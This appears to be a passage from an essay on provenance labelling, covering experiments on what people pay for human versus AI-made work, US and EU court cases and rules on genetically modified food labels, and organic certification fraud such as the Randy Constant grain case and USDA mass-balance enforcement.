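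The value of other records also depends on how they were made. A hotel review that describes the rooms as quiet is useful if the writer slept there, but a generated review with the same words is worthless even if the rooms happen to be quiet. A pollster could learn nothing about what people think from a thousand generated answers, even if they matched a thousand real ones.

Knowing that a picture came from a camera is not enough, because a false caption can pass off a picture of a different bridge, or of the same bridge after a flood twenty years ago. "Made with AI" is also too crude a label, because the viewer needs to know whether the scene determined the parts of the image that matter. It did if a photographer only used AI to remove grain from a dark picture, but not if the photographer used it to add a car to the wreckage. This is still a claim about how the image was made, and when the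 image is used as evidence, it matters more than anything a laboratory could measure in the file.

### What people pay when the product is the same

Surveys suggest that people would pay much more for human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for work by AI. But respondents don't have to spend the money they say they would, and food research has long shown that such answers can overstate what people pay. Kysar cites a survey in which Americans said they would pay 50 to 62% more for vegetable oil without genetically modified ingredients. In US experimental auctions, shoppers bid at most 14% less for food labeled as genetically modified. The foods and methods differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

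Abel and Johnson had every participant read the first part of the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told half that AI wrote it and let the other half believe that Brown did. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers drew the amount of money or typing required at random and held people to their answers, so nobody gained by exaggerating.

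The AI label lowered readers' ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, a modest but clear drop. Readers found the writing more predictable and less authentic. A story may mean less if nobody meant anything by it, but the same words cannot be more predictable under one label than another, so at least part of the drop came from a mistake about the text itself.

The two groups offered nearly the same amounts, differing by 0.2 cents on an average of about 18 cents and by a few seconds of typing. Even the participants who said they valued human writing more offered about as much under either label, although they rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a small effect on payment. But the readers had already reached the middle of the story and may have wanted to know how it ended. They also decided in private, so paying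 for human work could not impress anyone.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,025 people make or buy simple computer games. Buyers stated what they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it. When they were not told a game's origin, they offered an average of 6.8 cents more for games that AI had designed alone than for games by human participants. When they were told, the difference was 6.0 cents, statistically the same. Buyers could not tell the origin on their own, since they gave AI games a 59% chance of being human work and human games 58%. Those who were told later recalled the origin correctly for about 93% of the games, so they had not overlooked the notice.

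The experiment also tested the argument from jobs. Some buyers learned that their payment would go to the human designer, and others that it would not affect what the designer earned. This made no difference to what they offered. That is evidence against a general willingness to pay for human work, but the "human" games were only partly human work. Their designers gave instructions to an AI coding agent, and buyers were told this, so they were choosing between human and machine ideas for a game that a machine had coded in either case. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that the result extends to markets with star authors, such as books and music.

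Art may be different. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half of them lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI images in similar styles. People generally could not tell which were which, even when they felt sure. The researchers concluded that human artists may be able to protect their prices by clearly separating their work from AI images. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports earlier experiments in which people also judged work more valuable when the description named a human maker. But the short-story experiment showed that how much people say they value a work can differ greatly from what they pay for it.

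Outside the laboratory, people do pay for how things are made. Sales of organic dairy products in the United States grew more than fivefold between 1994 and 1999, and worldwide sales of goods with a Fairtrade label, which certifies better terms for producers, reached $260 million in 2002. Fairtrade coffee is the clearer example, because its label concerns the growers and not the taste, whereas many people buy organic milk hoping it is healthier. Fairtrade buyers can also return to the same brand for years and keep the packet where visitors will see it. People can do neither with a stranger's computer game that they play alone for a minute, so the experiments may have tested the preference for human work where it was weakest.

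## Genetically modified food in court: production history or detectable content

Whether a government may make sellers describe how they produce food is a separate question from whether shoppers will pay for it. Since the 1990s, American courts have heard several disputes about foods that differ in how farmers produced them but, as far as laboratories can tell, in little or nothing else. Some plaintiffs wanted governments to require labels on such foods, and others wanted to get rid of the labels.

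### Milk from treated cows

In 1993 the FDA approved recombinant bovine somatotropin (rBST), a version of a natural cow hormone that Monsanto made with genetically modified bacteria. Injecting cows with it increases their milk production. The FDA found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, so it did not require a label. But a 1994 Vermont law required sellers to identify milk from treated cows. They could do this with a blue mark on the package or shelf, and shops had to post a sign that explained the mark and repeated the FDA's finding.

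Dairy manufacturers sued, and in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Vermont, New York and Connecticut, ruled for them two to one. The majority applied the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, from the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980). The test requires that the government have a substantial interest, that its rule directly advance that interest, and that the rule burden no more speech than necessary.

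Vermont failed at the first step. The majority understood the state to be relying on the public's wish to know, not on any danger to health. Judge Altimari wrote that "consumer curiosity alone" was too weak a reason to make a company disclose even an accurate fact. Otherwise, he reasoned, a state could require disclosure of which grains a herd ate or how old the cattle were at slaughter. He added that shoppers who cared could buy from dairies that volunteered the information.

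Judge Leval dissented, mainly because he read the record differently. Vermonters had told the state that they worried about their own health, the health of the cows, the effects of biotechnology and the survival of small dairy farms. Three of those four worries do not concern the contents of the milk. Kysar defends reasons of this kind. The majority held that Vermont had not relied on them, not that they were worthless, so a state that did rely on them might still win.

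In 1998 a coalition that included scientists and clergy asked a court to make the federal government require labels on genetically modified food. Federal food law treats a label as misleading if it leaves out a "material" fact. The coalition argued that genetic modification was material because shoppers wanted to know about it and some needed to know in order to keep religious dietary rules. The FDA replied that a fact is material only if it concerns a difference in the food itself. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), Judge Kollar-Kotelly accepted the FDA's reading, under which the agency may consider what shoppers want only after it finds a real difference in the food. She doubted that the agency had the power to require a label because of public demand alone. She also held that the FDA's policy of not requiring labels put no pressure on anyone to abandon a religious practice.

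Her ruling partly deferred to the agency. At the time, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. A judge hearing the same case now would have to decide independently what "material" means.

Dairies that did not use rBST wanted to say so on their labels. In 1994 the FDA advised them to avoid "rBST-free", since all milk contains the natural hormone. It suggested saying instead that the milk came from untreated cows, preferably with a note that no significant difference had been shown between milk from treated and untreated cows. Because no test could confirm the claim, the agency suggested that states check it through records.

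Ohio went further in 2008 and banned phrases such as "rbST free" because it said they implied a difference that did not exist. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, struck down that ban in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Boggs* (2010). The judges pointed to evidence that milk from treated cows did differ, such as in its level of a growth factor. They also noted that scientists might have failed to find the artificial hormone in ordinary milk only because they lacked an adequate test. Ohio could still require dairies that advertised untreated cows to also print the FDA's finding, but the court rejected its strict rules on where to print it.

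### Compelled facts and the birthplace of a steak

Courts also have a less strict test for laws that make sellers disclose facts. It comes from the case of Philip Zauderer, a lawyer who advertised in Ohio newspapers for clients among women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him, and in 1985 the Supreme Court upheld the part of the reprimand that concerned this omission.

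Under *Zauderer*, a government may require sellers to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer, if the requirement is reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that sellers have little constitutional interest in keeping facts from their customers. Unlike *Central Hudson*, *Zauderer* does not require the government to show that its rule is the narrowest that would work, so the choice of test often decides the case.

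The disclosure rule in *Zauderer* was meant to prevent deception, and judges disagreed for years about whether its test also covered rules with other purposes. A milk carton that doesn't mention hormones isn't deceptive unless silence counts as a claim. The *Amestoy* majority did not apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test.

The disagreement came to a head over meat labels. In 2013 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required packages of beef, pork and some other meats to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A label might read "Born in Canada, raised and slaughtered in the United States". Cooks could not taste where an animal came from. Meat packers sued, partly because the rule stopped them from mixing animals with different histories under one label.

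In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the origin-labeling rule. It held that *Zauderer* applies to purposes other than preventing deception. It also found the government's purpose adequate for reasons specific to origin: the United States had required origin marks on many goods for more than a century, shoppers had shown interest in seeing them on food, and the marks could help people respond to a food poisoning outbreak. Judge Williams wrote that this history lifted origin labels well above "idle curiosity". Judge Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, warned that a general interest in informing consumers cannot be enough, because it would justify every possible disclosure rule.

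The beef and pork labels lasted little more than a year after the ruling. Canada and Mexico had complained to the World Trade Organization. Its appeal judges objected that the rule made ranchers and packers trace far more information than appeared on packages, at a cost that fell mostly on imported animals. After the organization authorised retaliation worth about $1 billion a year, Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork in December 2015.

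The word "uncontroversial" has since become more important. California required some clinics to post a notice about state-funded abortions. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to that notice because it did not describe the clinics' own services and its subject was plainly controversial. Companies that challenge AI disclosure laws also argue over what counts as "uncontroversial".

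### Vermont tries again

Vermont passed another labelling law, Act 120, in 2014. From July 2016, it required food made wholly or partly from genetically modified crops to carry a notice such as "produced with genetic engineering". The notice described how the food was made, so it applied to sugar and oil as well as sweetcorn. It did not apply to meat or milk from animals fed modified crops, which left out one of the largest uses of those crops.

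This time the legislature had recorded its reasons, including health, the environment and religious practice. The Grocery Manufacturers Association and other trade groups sued, and in *Grocery Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2015) Judge Reiss refused to suspend the notice. She distinguished *Amestoy* because Vermont now claimed more than curiosity. The Second Circuit had encouraged this reading in 2001, when it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury. She then applied *Zauderer*. The manufacturers argued that genetic engineering is controversial, but the notice stated a fact about production and made no claim about the food's safety.

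The act also barred sellers from calling such food "natural". The judge thought the manufacturers would probably win their challenge to this ban, because the state could not clearly define the word, but she declined to suspend it because they had not shown that it would do them irreparable harm.

The manufacturers appealed. Before the Second Circuit ruled, Congress passed a national law that displaced Vermont's Act 120, which had been in force for about four weeks.

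### Congress asks what the food contains

In July 2016, Congress told the USDA to create a single national label for bioengineered food and barred states from requiring their own. Covington's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates USDA's Exemption for Highly Refined Foods* (2025), a law firm's briefing, quotes the law's definition. A food is bioengineered if it "contains genetic material" that has been modified by recombinant DNA techniques, and if conventional breeding or nature could not have produced the same modification. The definition depends on both how the food was made and what it contains, so a food made from a modified plant falls outside it if the food contains no modified genetic material.

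Refined sugar shows why the wording matters. Nearly all the sugar beet that American farmers grow is genetically modified. Refining removes the DNA and almost everything else except the sucrose, which is chemically identical to the sucrose in cane sugar. Vermont's notice would have appeared on the beet sugar but not on the cane sugar.

The USDA had to decide whether beet sugar "contains" modified genetic material. It had put thirty questions about the new label to the public in 2017 and, according to USDA's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), received more than 112,000 responses. The final rule took the sugar industry's side of the question. A food did not contain modified genetic material if the material was "not detectable", and a company could show this in any of three ways:

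- with records showing that the ingredients came from crops that nobody had modified
- with records showing that the company used a refining process that somebody had validated, meaning that tests had once shown it to leave no detectable modified DNA
- with a suitable test of the food itself

The USDA had replaced a label about how the beet was produced with one about what a laboratory could detect in the food, an idea familiar to critics of process labels. But only the last of the three methods requires testing the food. The other two depend on paperwork about where a crop came from or how it was refined, so the USDA's product claim rested largely on process records. The agency also enforces the rule by checking records, and it cannot recall a food for lacking the label, according to Haynes Boone's *USDA's Bioengineered Disclosure Rule Faces Changes* (2025), another law firm's briefing.

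Congress had also anticipated that companies might exploit a narrow definition, so it barred them from calling a food "non-GMO" merely because the food needs no federal label. But organic certification is enough to support that claim, even though organic certifiers mainly inspect how a farm operates.

### "Not detectable" and "does not contain"

A group of food retailers and campaigners sued the USDA in 2020, including Natural Grocers, a chain of 162 shops in 20 states that promises not to sell genetically modified food. The chain complained that, because refined ingredients carried no label, it had to pay to find out which products came from modified crops. The trade groups for sugar beet growers and processors joined the case on the government's side.

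A trial judge in California upheld the exemption in 2022. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed him on 31 October 2025 in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins*. Judge Collins, writing for all three judges, began with the dictionary definition of "contain", which is to have something within. He treated whether a food has modified DNA within it as a separate question from whether a particular method can find that DNA.

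The USDA replied that courts require only that a fact be more likely true than not, so a company that proves nobody can detect modified DNA in its sugar has done enough to prove there is none. The argument is reasonable, since a good test that finds nothing is evidence that nothing is there. Judge Collins rejected it based on how the rule worked in practice.

The USDA acknowledged in the rule that a test might not be "sufficiently sensitive" to detect DNA that was present, but it never set a required level of sensitivity. Detection limits vary between methods, and a negative result shows only that the amount of DNA is below the limit of the method used. The USDA also acknowledged that a food exempt today would need a label if a better test detected modified DNA in it, so sugar could lose its exemption without any change in its composition.

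The validated-process method was weaker still. Once a company had validated its refining process, it did not need to test the food again unless the process changed significantly. A refiner could therefore keep using the exemption even after a new test could detect modified DNA in its sugar. The government's lawyers said companies would generally have to adopt better tests, but could not point to any words in the rule that required this.

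The reasoning applies to every label that relies on a negative test. Failing to find a watermark in an image does not show that nobody used AI, just as failing to find rBST in milk did not show that it was absent. No test can establish even a claim about the product itself, such as "contains no modified DNA". A test can establish that a food contains less than a given amount, as measured by a given method, but the USDA's rule had specified neither the amount nor the method.

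The retailers won only in part. The court rejected their argument that the law covers every food made from a modified crop, however thoroughly refined, because Congress had also told the USDA to determine the "amounts" of a bioengineered substance that make a food count as bioengineered. The agency can therefore set a threshold, including one at the limit of detection. Food below it would still contain modified DNA under the statute, but the USDA could openly exempt it as a matter of policy.

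The USDA could not use that power to defend the exemption in its 2018 rule. Courts judge a discretionary decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the USDA had said that the exemption followed from the plain meaning of the statute. It had used its power over amounts only for accidental contamination, allowing up to 5% of each ingredient, and had expressly refused the same allowance for modified ingredients that companies used on purpose.

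### The word and the code on the package

Two other disputes in the case were about whether shoppers could understand the information and get access to it. The retailers objected to the word "bioengineered", which several shoppers told the court they found confusing, and wanted the familiar "GMO" or "genetically engineered". The Ninth Circuit let the USDA keep "bioengineered". The agency had reason to think the familiar terms were broader, because people could take them to include techniques such as gene editing that may fall outside the statute. It was also entitled to want a single term on every package.

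Congress barred states from requiring labels about whether food is "genetically engineered", a phrase the USDA reads more broadly than "bioengineered". Under that reading, some foods need no federal label, and states may not require one either.

The retailers had more success challenging QR codes. Congress had let manufacturers choose between words, a symbol and an electronic link on the package. It had also told the USDA to study whether shoppers could use the links, and to provide "additional and comparable options" if they could not. After Deloitte did the study, the USDA concluded that the links did not give people enough access under ordinary shopping conditions. It kept the links anyway and added an option for packages to carry only an instruction to send a text message.

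The trial judge found both options unlawful because the USDA should have repaired the electronic link and had no power to invent a fourth kind of label. But he left both in force while the agency rewrote them, to avoid disrupting the food industry. The Ninth Circuit ruled that he should have set an end date. Tens of thousands of products already carried digital links in 2018, and manufacturers needed time to change them, but a deadline far enough ahead would give them that time.

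### The rule goes back to the USDA

The retailers then asked for both sets of provisions to end on 1 January 2028, as Begley, Schultz and Howard (2026) report in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*. The government accepted that date for the refined-food exemption but asked for another year for the links and text messages, because companies would first need to know which foods required a label. In August 2026 the trial court chose 1 January 2028 for both. Keller and Heckman's *Court Sets Jan. 1, 2028, Deadline for Bioengineered Food Labeling Changes* reports that the court refused the extra year because it would prolong inadequate access to the information.

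In its brief, the government called the USDA's mistake minor, a matter of citing the wrong legal power, and said the agency could adopt the same exemption again. The Ninth Circuit left room for this in principle, but a new rule would need a threshold, and the agency would have to defend that threshold as a choice instead of presenting it as the meaning of a word.

The USDA planned to propose a new definition in August 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*) and had told the court that it would finish by the end of the year. *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline*, a 24 August alert from the law firm Wiley, still described that proposal as forthcoming. The proposal on electronic labels is due in spring 2027, after another study of whether shoppers can use them.

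If no replacement is in force by the deadline, companies that use QR codes or text messages will have to print words or a symbol instead. The rule for refined sugar would be less clear. Haynes Boone expects the statute's own test to apply, which is whether the food contains modified genetic material, and advises manufacturers to disclose if they cannot substantiate that it does not. A refiner could comply either by labelling its sugar or by trying to show, with better and better tests, that it contains no such material. Most would presumably find the label cheaper, so American practice would come close to labelling by process, which Congress never required.

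In *Amestoy*, *Boggs*, *American Meat Institute* and *Sorrell*, judges decided how far a government may compel or forbid commercial speech, and their answers depended heavily on the reasons the government gave. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity* and *Natural Grocers*, they interpreted statutes. None of them had to decide which kind of label is wiser. American law therefore has no general rule against process labels, but a government that wants to require one needs a better reason than consumer curiosity. Once a legislature has defined a label by content, an agency cannot redefine content as only what a test can detect.

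### Europe follows the paperwork

The European Union (EU) started from a position close to the USDA's. Its 1998 rules for modified soya and maize exempted food that contained neither the modified DNA nor the protein it produces. EU lawmakers dropped that exemption in 2003, so oil from modified soybeans now needs a label saying it comes from genetically modified soya, even if no laboratory could tell it from other soya oil.

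The EU enforces this mainly through *traceability*, a duty to pass information along the supply chain. A company that sells modified soybeans must tell the buyer in writing that they are modified and give the code that identifies the variety. The oil mill must tell the food manufacturer that its oil comes from modified beans. Each company keeps records of its suppliers and customers for five years. Inspectors can also test a sample of the beans at the port, while the DNA is intact, and compare the result with the documents. After milling, they can check only the documents.

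EU lawmakers chose not to trace production history all the way back, even though their system is the most committed to it. Traces of modified material up to 0.9% of an ingredient need no label if they are accidental or technically unavoidable. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed also need no label, because the EU distinguishes between food produced *from* a modified organism and food produced *with* one. Vermont and Congress exempted these animal products too.

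Gene editing can make small changes in a plant's DNA that could also have arisen through ordinary mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such new techniques fall under the rules for genetically modified organisms, so food from them needed labels. Inspectors could not enforce this reliably. A test can find a known change in a wheat plant, but it often cannot show whether the change came from editing or ordinary mutation, and exporters in countries that do not regulate such plants may have no documents to pass on.

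In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise that divides edited plants into two categories. Both institutions then had to adopt it formally. Plants with only a few changes, of a kind that could have come from conventional breeding, would be largely exempt from the rules on modified organisms, and food from them would carry no label. Plants with more complex changes would stay under the old rules, including labelling and traceability. The compromise also keeps plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides out of the exempt category, although they may be no easier for a laboratory to identify than the exempt plants.

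For the exempt plants, the EU is moving towards the line that Congress drew in 2016, when it left out changes that breeding or nature could have produced. But the plants' history would still matter under the compromise, because bags of seed would carry a label and organic farmers could not use the plants. An organic inspector checking whether a farmer's wheat came from edited seed could learn little from the wheat itself and would have to ask for the seed invoices.

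## Organic certification: how fraud succeeded and what exposed it

An inspector who asks an organic farmer for seed invoices has to trust that they are genuine. American organic certification has relied on such records since 2002. It is a practical test of the critics' first premise because shoppers pay a lot more for a claim they cannot check.

The USDA's organic rules forbid genetically modified seed, antibiotics, growth hormones and many synthetic chemicals, and they also cover practices such as crop rotation and soil care. Certifiers, which can be private firms or government agencies, do most of the inspecting. In July 2023, 75 USDA-accredited certifiers oversaw more than 45,000 farms and businesses worldwide, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *National Organic Program* (2023).

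The Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) describes how organic certification works. A certifier hired by the farm visits once a year, compares what it sees with the farm's written plan and reviews the records. It may also take samples. If it finds a violation, it can demand a correction, and it can suspend or revoke the farm's certificate if the farm doesn't make one.

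According to USDA guidance, the certificate allows a farm to sell its products as organic. It doesn't limit how much can be sold, so a dealer with a certificate for a few fields could show the same document to every customer, wherever the grain came from.

### Eleven million bushels

Randy Constant farmed and traded grain from Chillicothe, Missouri, where he had been president of the school board. In June 2017, a farming magazine named him one of ten successful farmers to watch, and federal agents searched his house. These details come from a *Kansas City Star* investigation, which the Salina Post reprinted as *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020).

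The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, which prosecuted Constant, gave these figures in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). He admitted misleading customers from 2010 to 2017 in a scheme involving at least $142 million in grain sales. He sold more than 11.5 million bushels in those years and falsely marketed over 90% of them as organic. His 2016 sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans.

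Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields in Nebraska and Missouri. Some of it came from growers who did not farm organically, and he mixed some with organic grain. Some did come from his certified fields, but workers had sprayed those fields with banned chemicals. One of those workers, John Burton, also sold Constant ordinary grain at a premium, according to *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison for His Role* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, 2019). Constant received 122 months in prison, and Burton and three Nebraska farmers received between 3 and 24 months.

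The sales averaged about $12 a bushel, and the *Star* estimated that the grain was worth about half that. Constant therefore made roughly $6 extra on each bushel by selling it as organic. Most of the grain fed chickens and cattle, whose owners sold the meat as organic. Many of them presumably believed, mistakenly, that it was.

Shoppers could not have noticed the fraud, and they kept buying for years, as McCluskey's model predicts when customers never find out. Clarence Mock, a lawyer for one of the Nebraska farmers, asked how anyone could tell what a chicken had eaten, and told the *Star* that "nobody really lost any money". But shoppers had paid extra for something they did not get, and prosecutors said grain falsely sold as organic had hurt organic farmers who followed the law. The judge called the damage "incalculable".

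### What the visits and the tests missed

Constant's certifier for more than a decade was Quality Assurance International, a leading firm in the industry. In 2007 or 2008 it sent Maryann Kohl to inspect his operation. She knew Constant from the Missouri Organic Association and had travelled to Britain with him on a trade mission. She found nothing wrong and told the *Star* that she had not been lenient. She may well be right, since an inspector who walks over a certified field cannot see grain grown on someone else's land, and a farmer who keeps a second set of books can show her the clean one. *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, reports that one of Constant's associates later admitted falsely signing documents related to the scheme.

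Laboratory tests did once show that soybeans Constant sold as organic were genetically modified. The buyer was Nevada Soy Product, which pressed a railcar of them for oil. In 2007 a trade magazine reported that one of the company's customers had cancelled a purchase after tests found the modification. Bob Rewinkle, a co-owner, tested his own samples and got the same result. He lost about $100,000. Constant denied wrongdoing. Rewinkle reported the beans to his certifier, the state of Nevada, and never heard from the USDA. The state told the *Star* that it has no record of the matter.

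The *Star* concluded that Constant learned from this never to pass off genetically modified grain again. The 11.5 million bushels he sold afterwards were ordinary, unmodified corn and soybeans, so the test that caught him in Nevada would have found nothing. A test for one trace checks only the part of a claim that leaves that trace, so a careful cheat can avoid detection by lying only about the rest.

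Banned sprays leave residues that wash away, so inspectors have to take samples at the right time. The USDA's inspector general reported in 2010 that none of the four certifiers it reviewed was testing any of their 5,000 operations, although Congress had called for periodic tests twenty years earlier. Certifiers must now test at least 5% of their operations each year, and they choose which ones. In a discussion paper that the USDA published, several commenters on the requirement said that tests rarely come back positive and doubted that they were worth the money. Positives may be rare because few farms cheat or because inspectors take samples too late, and the results alone cannot show which.

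Farms pay their certifiers, so one might suspect that certifiers go easy on them. *Just the Facts, Please*, the Organic Trade Association's reply to a *New Yorker* article about the Constant case, rejects that suspicion. The association, which represents organic businesses, says that a certifier loses little if one farm leaves but cannot survive a reputation for false certificates. But careless inspections usually go unnoticed, because outsiders can't easily judge an inspection's quality, so the risk to a certifier's reputation is a weaker deterrent than the association suggests. Quality Assurance International, which said that Constant's "highly-organized and sophisticated enterprise" had deceived its inspectors, is still in business, and its accreditation runs to April 2027 according to the USDA's *Audit & Corrective Action Report* (2025).

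Nothing in the public record proves that the fees made the firm careless. The Nevada case also suggests that fees are only part of the problem, since the certifier there was a state government and its inquiry led nowhere. Even an inspector whom the farm doesn't pay needs the time and legal power to trace grain after it leaves the farm.

### Too much grain for the land

A competitor exposed Constant. Anthony Morfitt, one of the prosecutors, told the *Star* that somebody in the organic grain trade had noticed Constant "flooding the market" with too much grain at too low a price. But Mark Kastel, who runs a watchdog group for the organic industry, told St. Louis Public Radio that the fraud ended when buyers' tests found modified genes. Morfitt was closer to the case, and Kastel may have been thinking of earlier tests. In both accounts, people in the grain trade, not the yearly inspectors, raised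 the alarm.

The competitor had done a rough *mass-balance check*, which compares the quantity sold under a claim with the quantity that could have been produced under it. A farm cannot honestly sell more organic grain than it harvested, bought from other organic farms and had in store. Suppose, with invented figures, that a farmer has 1,000 certified acres, a good organic yield is 150 bushels an acre, and he buys no grain. He can then sell about 150,000 bushels a year. If he sells 900,000, an inspector can tell, without testing the grain, that at least 750,000 came from somewhere else.

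The check needs an accurate figure for total sales, and the seller can't be relied on to provide it. Glen Borgerding, who ran a company with Constant until they split up, suspects that in 2006 its books recorded only about a third of what Constant was selling as organic. He thinks the rest went through another company that he didn't know about. An inspector who relied on the joint company's books could have found that they balanced. So the figure has to come from the buyers, or from somebody who can add up their purchases.

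The check also doesn't catch a farmer who sprays his own certified fields, because he sells only what he grew. The table compares the two main ways Constant cheated. Mixing organic grain with bought grain is a version of the first.

| | Comparing sales with land | Testing for modified genes | Testing for residues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buying ordinary grain and reselling it as organic** | Exposes it, if the inspector sees all the sales | Exposes it only if the grain is genetically modified | Seldom exposes it, because residues wash off |
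| **Spraying certified fields** | Misses it, unless the yield is implausibly high | Misses it | Exposes it, if the sample comes soon after the spraying |

Comparing a farm's sales with what its land could grow misses small frauds. After a poor harvest, a farmer could top up his crop with ordinary grain and still sell no more than in a normal year. The comparison is best at catching large frauds, which also do the most damage to honest farmers. In 2016 a court sentenced Bernard Saul of Idaho to three years in custody for selling far more alfalfa seed as organic than his farm could have produced. Land strictly limits what a farm can grow, whereas a seal for human-made books would have only a vague limit to check against, the amount a person can write in a year.

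### A system with a soft spot

In his November 2021 *New Yorker* article, Ian Parker wrote that the real difference between a ton of organic soybeans and a ton of conventional ones is "the story you can tell about them". The Organic Trade Association answered that organic farming is a system and not "the presence or absence of a single trait or substance". The standard covers soil quality, biodiversity and the treatment of animals, which no test of a soybean can measure. The association compared certification to a mechanic's inspection of a car, in which a test may help but somebody still has to look at the car.

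No single test should be expected to prove that a crop is organic. A crop with no residues could still come from a farm that neglected its soil. Organic crops may also contain some residue, losing their status only when a banned pesticide reaches 5% of the level that the Environmental Protection Agency tolerates in food. Certifying only what a laboratory can find would mean dropping most of the standard, including parts that many buyers care about.

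But Parker's complaint was about proof, and the association conceded that he had found "one legitimate soft spot", which was making sure that sales are consistent with acreage. It said inspectors should already have been checking this at every visit. Constant's case suggests that the check was either missing or easy to evade. A claim about a whole system of farming can therefore be partly verifiable, because inspectors can compare sales with acreage even though nobody can measure biodiversity in a shipment.

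### Certificates that run out

The USDA's (2023) Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, enforced since 19 March 2024, makes that counting compulsory. Certifiers must do a mass-balance audit at each yearly inspection and trace products back to the previous certified business. They must also make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the operations they certify.

The rule also now requires most brokers, traders and importers to have their own organic certificates. The USDA illustrates the problem with corn fed to organic laying hens. The corn could pass through an uncertified truck, trader, warehouse, railway and barge before it reached a feed mill, and an uncertified broker could keep the buyer and seller anonymous to each other. In a case that led to a South Dakota man's conviction, a group of fraudsters lost its organic certificates and then set up new brokerage firms, which didn't need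 them.

Every organic shipment from abroad also needs an import certificate stating its origin, quantity and product type. Unlike a farm's certificate, it covers a fixed amount, so an importer cannot reuse it for another shipment. The USDA had learned why this mattered in 2017, when an investigation found that three shipments of "organic" corn and soybeans, each of at least 36 million pounds, had come from uncertified producers around the Black Sea. Sales records showed that the original sellers had charged ordinary prices. By the time of the investigation, buyers had already received about 21 million pounds of one shipment, mostly as animal feed. *USDA audit finds National Organic Program had few controls to monitor imports* (Clayton, 2017) reported that the department's inspector general criticised its weak control of imports the same year.

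Two shipments of pea protein at the port of Long Beach, described in a 2026 issue of the USDA's enforcement bulletin *Organic Insider*, show how the new checks complement each other. Officials stopped one based on its paperwork alone, because it carried the official organic seal but had neither a certified importer nor a valid import certificate. They stopped the other because a sample contained a banned substance. Together the shipments weighed more than 21 tons, and the exporter temporarily lost its certification.

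A positive test does not always mean that anyone lied. Another issue of the USDA's *Organic Insider* describes organic raspberries from Mexico that tested positive in 2025 because the grower had sprayed non-organic onion fields and then used the same poorly cleaned equipment on the organic fields. The test correctly showed that the berries broke the rules, but it took an investigation to establish why. The same issue describes two importers of Chinese goods whom officials found through irregularities in import data. One of them could not show that its plant extracts and juices were organic.

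Officials have also applied the mass-balance idea to a whole country. The United States bought $552 million of organic beef from Uruguay in 2025, and the USDA sent staff there to check whether that was plausible. They concluded that Uruguay has enough organic cattle to supply that much beef, but they also found weaknesses in how certifiers tracked the animals, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026), a reprint of the department's November bulletin. Having enough cattle doesn't prove that all the beef sold as organic was organic.

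### How much fraud remains

The USDA received 755 complaints in the 2025 fiscal year and resolved 700 cases, 241 of them at intake. Jennifer Tucker, who runs the organic programme, reported these figures to its advisory board in January 2026 (Tucker (2026), in *National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board (NOSB)*). Complaints are a poor measure of fraud. Most of the cases open at the end of 2023 concerned uncertified businesses that called their goods organic, and only 12% were classed as fraud. Skilled fraud by a certified business attracts no complaint until somebody checks whether its quantities add up.

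Penalties totaled a little over $845,000 in the 2025 fiscal year. The maximum civil fine in 2024 was $22,392 per violation. A cheat earning the same premium as Constant would gain that much on fewer than five truckloads of grain, so the fine deters a large dealer only if officials count each load as a separate violation. Prison is the more serious threat, but prosecutors have brought few criminal cases.

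Tucker said in late 2024 that up to 95% of import certificates were valid, as Roseboro (2024) reported in *NOP's Jennifer Tucker is confident organic fraud is being stopped*. Her 2026 figures show only that 95% of certificates in 2025 matched the customs filings for the same goods. At about 3,500 certificates a week, the other 5% is about 175 mismatches a week. Even a match shows only that the two documents agree, and someone committing fraud can enter the same false information in both.

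In the same presentation, Tucker said that some certifiers still struggle with mass-balance and tracing exercises, and that some rely on subcontractors who lack the skills. In one audit, the USDA (2024) recorded that a certifier had rewritten its report forms to give inspectors adequate instructions for the mass-balance check. The Congressional Research Service adds that some businesses have had to wait for newly required certificates, and that the USDA has struggled with the number of import certificates.

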